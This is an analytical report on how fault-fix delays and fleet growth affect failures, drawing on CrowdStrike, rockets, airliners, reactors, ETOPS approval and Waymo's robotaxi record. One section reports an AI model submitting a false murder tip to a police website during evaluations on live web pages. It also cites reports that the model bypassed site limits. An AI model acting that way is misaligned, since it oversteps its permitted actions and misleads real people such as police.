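In the avionics example, the manufacturer sells ten units a month, each unit is in use 60% of the time, and the software fails once in 10,000 hours. The fleet grows linearly, so total hours grow with the square of time. The expected number of failures reaches ten after about 6.8 months. A one-month delay in the fix extends the period to 7.8 months, and (7.8/6.8)² is about 1.3, so the limit rises to 13 failures.

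| Fix delay | Limit on expected failures | Limit on expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1 month | 13 | 0.013 |
| 2 months | 17 | 0.017 |
| 3 months | 21 | 0.021 |

Even a three-month delay only roughly doubles the failures. If nobody fixed the fault, the same fleet would have about 790 failures in five years.

A delay in fixing faults adds more failures when the fleet grows faster. With no delay, the limit is ten failures whether the manufacturer sells ten units a month or 100. With a three-month delay, the limit is 21 failures at ten units a month and 58 at 100. Software that failed ten times as often would raise the limit as much as selling ten times as many units. To get back to 21 failures while selling 100 units a month, the engineers would have to finish the fix in just under a month.

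### A fleet that doubles every month

Bishop's example covers only linear growth. The following derivation is not Bishop's, but it applies the same equations to a fleet that starts at size A and grows exponentially at a rate g. Its total use by time t is

τ(t) = (A/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Running it for a further Δ gives

τ(t + Δ) = e^(gΔ)τ(t) + τ(Δ)

The limit on expected failures is therefore

e^(gΔ) × N/p_fix + λτ(Δ)

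The last term is the number of failures expected during the first Δ of the rollout, which is small if the fleet starts small. So the delay multiplies the original limit by at least e^(gΔ), the factor by which the fleet grows during the delay. A fleet that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months, so a three-month delay raises a limit of ten failures to at least 80, compared with 21 in the avionics example.

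This table gives the smallest multiplier for several delays and growth rates:

| Fix delay | Fleet doubles every year | Every 3 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 | about 8,000 |

The multiplier depends only on how many times the fleet doubles during the delay. A developer who will accept twice the original limit can let the fleet double once per fix delay, which is every three months if fixes take three months, or every week if they take a week.

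Growth does no harm by itself in this model. It matters because more copies are running while the engineers work on the fix. A fleet that is already large has the same problem even if it has stopped growing. Suppose an agent has one fault that causes a severe failure once in a million tasks, and each failure has a 50% chance of leading to a fix. The developer needs two failures on average to remove the fault:

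| Tasks per day | Time to reach two expected failures | Total expected with a 1-day delay | Total expected with a 1-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 days | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 1 million | 2 days | 3 | 9 |

A slow fix does less harm in the small fleet, but the fault takes more than six months to appear there. In the large fleet it appears within days, and the developer can avoid most of the extra failures by fixing it quickly.

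### The CrowdStrike update

A very fast rollout can do great harm even if the delay before a fix is short. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27, 78 minutes later. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it affected about 8.5 million computers, which is an average of about 109,000 a minute.

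CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. The faulty update was a data file that listed the signs of an attack that the program should look for, and the company did not stage those files.

The fault had been in customers' computers since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of a new type of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value for that input, so the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

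CrowdStrike says it trusted the new rules partly because four earlier rules of this type had worked as expected. But their success was little evidence that the new rules would work, because none of the four had used the part of the program that contained the fault.

The crashes were obvious and CrowdStrike could withdraw the file remotely, so p_fix was probably close to 1. If the update had stopped spreading at the first crash, Bishop's limit would have been about one failure, so nearly all the harm came from the 78-minute delay. The delay did so much harm because the new file went from no computers to millions in that time. In a fleet that doubles every month, a delay that short would add only about 0.1% to the number of failures. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers and waited 78 minutes, at most 1,000 would have crashed. The company has since started releasing these files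 in stages, waiting during each stage to collect data.

This fault would have been easy to catch in a small first stage because it crashed computers soon after they received the file, but a rare fault would probably get through.

A developer can also stop new failures before it has a permanent fix. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but it didn't expect to finish distributing the corrected program until August 9. In Bishop's model, failures stop accumulating as soon as people stop using the faulty part. For an agent, the equivalent might be switching off one permission, such as web access, while engineers look for the cause.

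### The false police tip

A developer cannot start on a fix, or switch anything off, until it knows about the failure. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

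*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A fleet that doubled every month would have grown about fivefold in the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the tip.

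The full fix delay was even longer, because Anthropic was still changing its training when it published an account of the case on October 9. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This resembles grounding a fleet, although it covered only the company's own tests.

The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. In Bishop's terms, the spam filter lowered p_acc. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the police could not complain about a tip they never saw. In Bishop's model, p_acc and p_fix are separate numbers, but a safeguard that makes failures harmless can also make them harder to notice. A developer that relies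 on complaints may then take much longer to find the fault, which could do real harm on a website without a filter.

### Harm outside the limit

Bishop assumes that fixes do not introduce new faults, and acknowledges that they occasionally do. A simple extension, again not Bishop's, shows how much this matters. If each fix introduces r new dangerous faults on average, the original N faults eventually lead to N/(1−r) in total, and the limit with no delay becomes

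N / [(1−r) × p_fix]

The limit rises by 25% when r is 0.2 and doubles when r is 0.5. If each fix introduces an average of one or more dangerous faults, there is no limit. Hurrying a fix could raise r or lower p_fix, which would offset some of the benefit of a shorter delay.

A fix also does not undo harm already done. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but roughly 99% of the affected program's installations were not back online until about July 29. Some harm is permanent. If 40% of an agent's failures caused permanent loss, the share Zhong and colleagues found among file-damage cases with a known outcome, a fault that took ten failures to fix would cause four such losses. The true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report serious damage, but it is unlikely to be close to the one in 1,000 that Bishop assumes for avionics.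 Bishop's accident figure is low largely because the aircraft have backups. If every failure caused an accident, the same fleet could expect up to ten accidents even with no fix delay.

The limit also doesn't show that early customers take most of the risk and later ones benefit from the fixes. Until engineers fix the avionics fault, it could cause an accident once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate aviation standards allow. The expected number of failures reaches ten when the manufacturer has sold only about 68 units. After five years it will have sold 600, and most of the later customers will probably never use the faulty version.

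Bishop concedes that early users could face a higher risk, and notes that regulators and safety standards do not accept this kind of argument. Bishop suggests it might be more acceptable as support for a claim that the critical software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, the avionics fleet would still have about a 98% chance of never having an accident caused by the software, even with a three-month fix delay.

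## What do aircraft, reactors and rockets show about early fleets?

If engineers find and fix faults as a design is used, it should fail less often over time. Rockets provide the clearest evidence because their failures are frequent enough to count and easy to notice.

### First flights of rockets

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, examined the first two flights of new or substantially modified rockets since 1980, including only developers that already had at least five successful launches. Fifteen of the 151 flights failed, or about one in ten.

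Completely new designs have done worse. Of the first launches of 48 rocket families, 25 succeeded, two partially succeeded and 21 failed, according to The Space Review. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reports that half of the maiden flights of brand-new rockets since 1990 were lost, but only three out of ten since 2000. Ten flights are too few to show that new rockets have become more reliable.

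Failure rates can go on falling for a hundred launches or more. These are the failure rates of three long-lived rocket families up to early 2002:

| Launches | Ariane 1–4 | Atlas | Proton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 12% | 26% | 30% |
| 51–100 | 6% | 16% | 14% |
| 101–150 | 0% (36 launches) | 12% | 4% |
| 151–200 | | 10% | 4% |
| 201–250 | | 12% | 8% |
| 251 onwards | | 0% (56 launches) | 6% (34 launches) |

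A power curve through two points for each rocket family, its failures after 50 launches and its failures over all launches, has a growth exponent β of about 0.4 for Ariane and Proton and 0.6 for Atlas. By this rough measure, the rockets improved at least as fast with use as the average defence programme. But the first and last Atlas launches were about four decades apart, and the rocket changed greatly in between. Launch count, calendar time and technology all advanced together, so the curve can't show which mattered most.

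The Aerospace Corporation (2019) used the record of more than 800 American and European launches to forecast the reliability of American national security launches. It found that the experience behind a rocket family was one of the strongest influences on reliability. Some of this apparent effect may come from selection, because companies are more likely to abandon rockets that keep failing. The study also found that medium rockets were more reliable than small or heavy ones.

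A rocket's estimated failure rate can also fall without any change to the rocket. Cross and Vesely estimate that a hypothetical new rocket has a 1-in-7 chance of failing on its first flight, and a 1-in-75 chance after ten successful flights. An ordinary Bayesian calculation gives almost exactly the same figures if it starts with a prior worth about one flight of evidence and adds ten successes, with no fixes. So the tenfold drop shows how much ten successes would reassure an observer, not how much rockets improve. The launch records do show fewer failures as the flight number rises, and Cross and Vesely found that failures came more or less at random after about ten flights.

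### Learning from failure

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of the orbital launch industry by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, concluded that launch organisations learn more from failures than from successes. However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the statistical test used in this study and several others. The test predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The paper applies it to simulated data in which every trial has the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning takes place. Most of the simulations still produce a statistically significant effect.

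The error comes from how the data are arranged. Of the trials that follow exactly two earlier failures, all are successes except the last, which is the third failure. That trial also has the most successes before it, so earlier successes seem to make failure more likely. To fit a constant failure rate, the calculation must offset this by making earlier failures seem to reduce the chance of later ones, which looks like learning.

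Launch companies may still learn a lot from failures, but this test is poor evidence of it. The paper proposes looking instead at the next few trials after each failure. Its analysis of liver transplants using this method found little sign of learning.

### Airliners

Fatal airliner accidents are much rarer than rocket failures, so the early record of a new airliner type is hard to interpret. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The rates for the first two generations are for the last year in which each made more than a million flights, and the other two are for 2025.

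| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

New technology probably explains part of the improvement, because the accidents it was designed to prevent became much rarer. Crews flew working aircraft into the ground at an 87% lower rate in generation 3 than in generation 2. Fatal losses of control were 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3.

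Industry-wide improvements in training or air traffic control can't easily explain the gap between the latest two generations, since their averages cover the same ten years. Differences in operators and routes might explain some of it. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving generation 3 aircraft. Two were cargo planes, and the third collided with a military helicopter. The count leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed that June, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights that year.

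These averages reveal little about small fleets. Each generation's curve starts in its tenth year of service, so the first point for generation 4 combines the Airbus A320's first flights with those made almost a decade later. By the rule of three, showing that a new type's fatal accident rate is below 0.04 per million flights would take 75 million flights without a fatal accident. That is more than three times the roughly 21 million flights that all generation 4 jets made in 2025.

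A serious fault can still become apparent early. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The fleet had made well under a million flights by the second crash. Airbus puts the MAX in generation 3, and at that generation's average fatal accident rate, even a million flights would have less than a 1% chance of including two fatal accidents. The two crashes had the same cause, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though one of the dozens of airliner types in service might eventually have two such early accidents by chance.

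Boeing was already working on a software change when a second 737 MAX crashed, 132 days after the first. Airlines had kept flying the MAX and adding more of them in the meantime, so the delay in fixing the software exposed a growing fleet to the fault. Earlier versions of the 737 had been flying since the 1960s, but their record provided no evidence about this software because they didn't have it.

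### Reactors after Three Mile Island

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to give a useful trend, so researchers have studied precursors, which are frequent, less harmful events that can lead to severe ones. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used unplanned outages, in which a malfunction forces a reactor to shut down. More than 70% of these outages began with a scram, a rapid shutdown that puts heavy stress on equipment and can set off further failures.

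David and colleagues followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991, a period that included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Compared with the period before 1980, the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%) in 1986–1991. These risks apply only while a reactor is running, so extra time switched off doesn't in itself lower them. The researchers also adjusted for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage.

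New reactors usually have many outages while engineers test and adjust their equipment. David and colleagues controlled for each reactor's first year so that these early outages wouldn't exaggerate the later improvement. All 47 reactors had been running for more than three years at the time of the accident, so the results describe a maturing fleet, not a new one.

The timing suggests that accumulated operation was not the main cause. Reactors usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, but these improved faster in their second decade. That fits the reforms that followed the accident, many of which took years to complete. Regulators increased inspections, and the power companies set up an institute to share operating experience and evaluate one another's plants. Over the next decade, the number of American reactors rose by 66%, while training staff grew eightfold and full-scale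 control-room simulators increased from 12 to 71. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, also treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in regulation.

Operator quality also seems to have mattered. In ten of the 11 groups in the sample that shared a site and an operator, the reactors had similar outage risks and improved by similar amounts. Reactors of similar design and age differed much more when different companies ran them. Most of the improvement came from the worst performers. Of the 15 reactors with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. David and colleagues doubt it, because the best performers did not get correspondingly worse.

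Their results also show that outages can be a misleading precursor. Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that melted down, had the lowest outage risk before the accident, at a quarter of the average. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages. Anyone judging reactors by outages alone would have trusted this one most.

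### Does a larger fleet fail less?

None of these studies measures the effect of fleet size separately. Cross and Vesely count a rocket's flights, Airbus groups aircraft by technology, and David and colleagues compare periods. As a fleet grows, it accumulates more use and usually gets newer equipment and more experienced operators, so a simple comparison of small and large fleets would not separate the effect of size from the effects of these other changes.

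The growth models don't predict a separate effect either, because in them reliability depends only on total use and the fixes made so far.

### Permission to fly further from an airport

Aviation regulators have made a good reliability record a condition of wider use. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the crew has to reach an airport on the other engine. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration relaxed this limit in steps, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 (FAA, 2007). Regulators call flights beyond the 60-minute limit extended operations, or ETOPS.

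Each step allows the same aircraft and engines to fly further from the nearest airport, which makes an engine failure more dangerous.

FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets two conditions for approval based on service. The worldwide fleet with the same combination of airframe and engine must have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, and its average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must be below a limit, which is stricter for longer diversions. The third column of this table shows the expected number of shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at exactly the permitted rate. The last column shows the chance that an engine with twice that rate would pass, if all those hours fell within one year.

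| Maximum diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 hours | Chance that an engine twice as bad passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 7% |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 12% |

For 120 minutes, about 12 shutdowns are enough to measure the rate reasonably well. An engine with half the permitted rate would pass about 99% of the time, so the test separates good engines from bad ones. At the strictest limit, 250,000 hours would be weak evidence, but a fleet that has already worked through the earlier steps will often have many more hours.

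This works because a single engine shutdown is a precursor to losing both engines. Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, a twin-engine aircraft has about a one-in-2,500 chance of losing an engine. If the engines fail independently, the other then has about a one-in-17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. The chance of losing both this way on one flight is about one in 40 million.

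Showing this directly would take about 125 million flights without a double engine failure. The 250,000 engine-hours amount to only 12,500 flights of this length, so counting failures of single engines reduces the evidence needed by a factor of about 10,000.

That saving depends on the engines failing independently. Contaminated fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The rules therefore restrict maintenance on both engines at once. An aircraft may also have to divert for reasons unrelated to its engines, such as a fire, and the engine shutdown rate doesn't show how well it would cope. The FAA requires the aircraft's fire suppression to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes, and requires at least three independent sources of electrical power.

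### Fixes, experience and withdrawal

Approval depends on more than the shutdown rate. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and its cause, along with cases in which an engine lost power without shutting down. It generally has to show an effective fix for each cause, unless the cause can't be identified, no fix is feasible or the fleet already meets the 0.02 or 0.01 target. An engine with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer provides a list of changes that should bring the rate down to 0.02. Those changes become part of the configuration and maintenance standard that the approval covers.

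Airlines also had to earn approval, and a good engine record was not enough if the airline had no experience of operating and maintaining the aircraft. Under the guidance in place before the 2007 rule, an airline normally needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the aircraft before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that level before moving to 180 minutes. The FAA could shorten these periods for an airline with equivalent experience.

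Approval also brings a continuing duty to keep the shutdown rate low. The FAA monitors the rate across the worldwide fleet. If it rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they are responding, and it can then order changes or withdraw the approval. The FAA can detect a decline in reliability this way because shutdowns still happen often enough to reveal one. If it counted only crashes, it might have no warning before the first one.

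Extended flights by twin-engine airliners increased from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. An industry can therefore increase its use of a permission about thirtyfold while reliability improves. The rule allowing these flights may not have caused the improvement, since engine technology and maintenance were also advancing.

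### The Boeing 777's early approval

The service requirement keeps a new airliner on routes close to airports for its first hours, even if its manufacturer designed it to cross oceans. For the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the FAA introduced "early ETOPS", a method that requires no service record.

The manufacturer must review the relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and show what it has done to prevent each one on the new design. It must design the engines and their supporting systems to meet the same shutdown targets of 0.02 or 0.01 per 1,000 hours, and test any technology that is new to the company. It runs the engine in a long ground test, then takes it apart completely to look for wear or damage that could have led to a shutdown. Test flights include maximum-length diversions with one engine off, and diversions with other important systems failed. The company must also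 test its maintenance procedures.

A tracking system records every problem from these tests and how the company resolved it. The system stays in place during early service so that engineers can correct problems before they cause more shutdowns. The types and frequency of failures during flight testing must also be consistent with those of already approved aircraft.

A third method combines the two. It requires only 15,000 engine-hours of service, plus most of the early-approval work and a flight test. An engine at the 0.02 limit would average 0.3 shutdowns in 15,000 hours, and even an engine five times worse would have a 22% chance of having none. Those hours may reveal an obvious problem, but they are too few to establish the shutdown rate, so the approval depends mainly on analysis and testing.

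The early method raises the prior confidence P in confidence bootstrapping, and the service method lengthens the record T. But the early method also depends on experience, because its first step requires a history of failures on similar aircraft. A company building something very different from its earlier products would have less relevant history to use.

### Consecutive launches or closer review

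NASA makes a similar trade between flight experience and engineering review when it chooses rockets for its spacecraft. NASA (2023) classifies new rockets with little or no flight history as high risk, those with a demonstrated reliability of 89% as medium risk, and those with 95% as low risk.

An earlier version of NASA's certification requirements offers three ways into the low-risk category:

| Successful flights required | Which rockets qualify | Technical review |
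|---|---|---|
| 14 in a row | Any rocket | Lightest |
| 6, including at least 3 in a row | A new version in an established family, from a company with a rocket already certified as low risk | NASA reviews the design |
| 3 in a row | The same | NASA audits manufacturing and quality control, reviews each subsystem, carries out independent analysis and assesses risks across the whole rocket |

A company can therefore replace 11 flights with a close examination by NASA, but only if it has already built a rocket that NASA trusts. Estimates by Cross and Vesely give some support for counting a rocket family's experience. Cross and Vesely consider a new rocket with a one-in-7.5 chance of failing on its first flight. If its boosters and upper-stage engines have already flown successfully on other rockets, the estimated chance of failure falls to about one in 11. They warn that new technology can still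 fail in ways nobody has seen before.

According to NASA, 14 successes in a row demonstrate 95% reliability at only 50% confidence, which means that a rocket with a 5% failure rate has about an even chance of achieving them. A rocket with a 10% failure rate has a 23% chance. For 95% confidence, NASA would need 59 successes in a row, which is more flights than many rockets ever make.

NASA limits the consequences of this uncertainty by matching the payload to the rocket. Its most valuable missions, such as the Europa Clipper probe, may fly only on low-risk rockets, while cheaper missions that can tolerate more risk may fly on rockets with no flight record. One of these was ESCAPADE, a pair of small Mars probes that flew on the second launch of Blue Origin's New Glenn. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin halfway through 4-flight certification* reports that New Glenn must complete four flights, followed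 by a data review, before it can carry American national security payloads. By NASA's measure, four successes would demonstrate only 84% reliability, so certification depends heavily on the review.

A rocket that flies uncrewed NASA missions can keep its certification after a failed launch if a NASA engineering board agrees with the company about the cause and the fix. By contrast, a single mishap removes the basis for confidence bootstrapping. NASA can be more lenient because it expects some rockets to fail and these missions carry no crew.

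## What have self-driving car fleets shown?

Self-driving cars are the closest case so far to a large fleet of AI agents. Much of their driving depends on software trained on data, and their developers keep updating it. The developers have widened its use in steps, first with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and later in more cities and on faster roads.

### Growth models and disengagements

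Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, often because the safety driver takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model assumes that a company's expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven that month × e^(a + bt)

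The rate per mile therefore changes by a factor of e^b each month, so a negative b means reliability growth. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
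| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. A decline of 7% a month would cut Cruise's rate by more than half in a year. Zoox's rate was flat, but Zoox had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

Under a plain Poisson model, Waymo's 2% monthly improvement is close to statistically significant. But the variance of its monthly counts was about twice what that model predicts, perhaps because its routes or mix of cars changed. Allowing for this extra variance makes the standard error about 40% larger, and the data are then consistent with no improvement. A flat trend doesn't prove that Waymo's fixes had stopped working, because on a power curve, a fleet that has already driven many miles improves slowly from month to month.

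In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They scored and recalibrated the models' forecasts, as Brocklehurst had recommended for ordinary software. They concluded that growth models used this way could help companies plan road tests, but that using disengagements per mile to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous.

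The number of disengagements depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and a hazard the driver misses is never counted. Better software can also make drivers trust the car too much, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. Companies judged on disengagements also have a reason to reduce the number without making the car safer, for instance by choosing easier routes.

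The trend would have been a poor guide to which company to trust. Cruise showed one of the clearest improvements, but it later lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo, which showed no measurable improvement, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

### Waymo's crash record

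Crashes are a better measure once nobody is behind the wheel. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It makes no adjustment for underreporting in the other two categories below. The approximate counts follow from the published rates and differences.

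| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The injury result is strong because it rests on many crashes. The serious-injury result rests on only three, but it is also unlikely to be luck. The long-run average over this distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

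The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national death rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven the same distance. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies to a system that has no deaths and stays unchanged over that distance. Waymo has updated its software throughout.

There are other reasons for caution. Waymo analyses its own record, although the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the work. The benchmark averages over drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, careful person in a new car. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its driving contributed, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The benchmark also excludes freeways.

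### Has the crash rate fallen with use?

Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has barely changed as its mileage has grown. Waymo put the reduction at 82% after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. Rounding could hide a small change, but if the benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles was between about 81% and 83%.

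Serious crashes appear to show more improvement, but there have been too few to be confident. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* put the reduction at 85% after 56 million miles, and it has since risen to 95%. These percentages imply about two serious crashes in the first 56 million miles and one in the next 215 million. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a one in nine chance of at least two of the three crashes happening in the first 56 million miles.

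The flat injury rate may reflect a floor like the one in the growth models. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total, and are only 48% below the benchmark, while crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below it. If other drivers cause many of the rear-end collisions by running into a Waymo, better software can't prevent most of them. Alternatively, the software may have improved, but harder driving in new areas offset the gain.

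Moving to new cities has not caused an obvious jump in injuries. The rates per million miles in Austin and Atlanta, two of the newer markets, are 0.52 and 0.81, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 in the three older ones. Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes, so it could still change a lot.

### A fleet that grew a hundredfold

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. The mileage in this table comes from Waymo (2023), CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Waymo's latest analysis.

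| Date | Size of the deployment | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | First million driverless miles | Two collisions serious enough to report to the police |
| September 2025 | 127 million miles | Cars begin driving past stopped school buses |
| November 2025 | About 3,000 cars; freeway rides begin | Waymo finishes installing a school-bus fix |
| June 2026 | 271 million miles; nearly 4,000 cars | Recall over construction zones |
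| November 2026 | 4,488 cars | Waymo stops using freeways; regulators re-examine the school-bus fix |

Almost none of the problems listed in the last column appear in the crash rates. The school-bus and construction-zone incidents were precursors, and they show more than the crash rates do about how faults enter a fleet and are removed.

### The school-bus fault

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, explains why some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. With the new predictions,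 the software sometimes classified a stopped Waymo car as blocking the bus and drove it past the stop arm to get it out of the way.

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles provided no evidence about this fault because it appeared only with the new version. Waymo deployed that version widely in mid-September. Through monitoring, it later traced the first known case to September 22, and all affected cars had the fix by November 17. The fix delay was 56 days, during which the fleet drove about 16 million miles, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported.

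Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour, roughly one for every 1.3 million miles. But the relevant rate is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because most miles involve no school bus.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

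On January 12, 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a different cause. The car stopped and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the human benchmark is not high. But the case shows that a software fix can remove one cause of a failure and leave others, including mistakes by the people who are supposed to catch errors.

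Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. NHTSA opened a review of the fix in November 2026. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and the cars had less exposure to school buses during the summer holidays.

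### A year on the freeway

Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Freeway driving was a new kind of task, and it exposed faults that city driving had not. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

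The problem continued after the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it because there were workers and equipment in the construction zones. Waymo had no software fix when it filed the recall, so it then disabled freeway driving nationwide and kept its cars operating elsewhere.

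Waymo's crash statistics cover only surface streets, so the good record there gave regulators little evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

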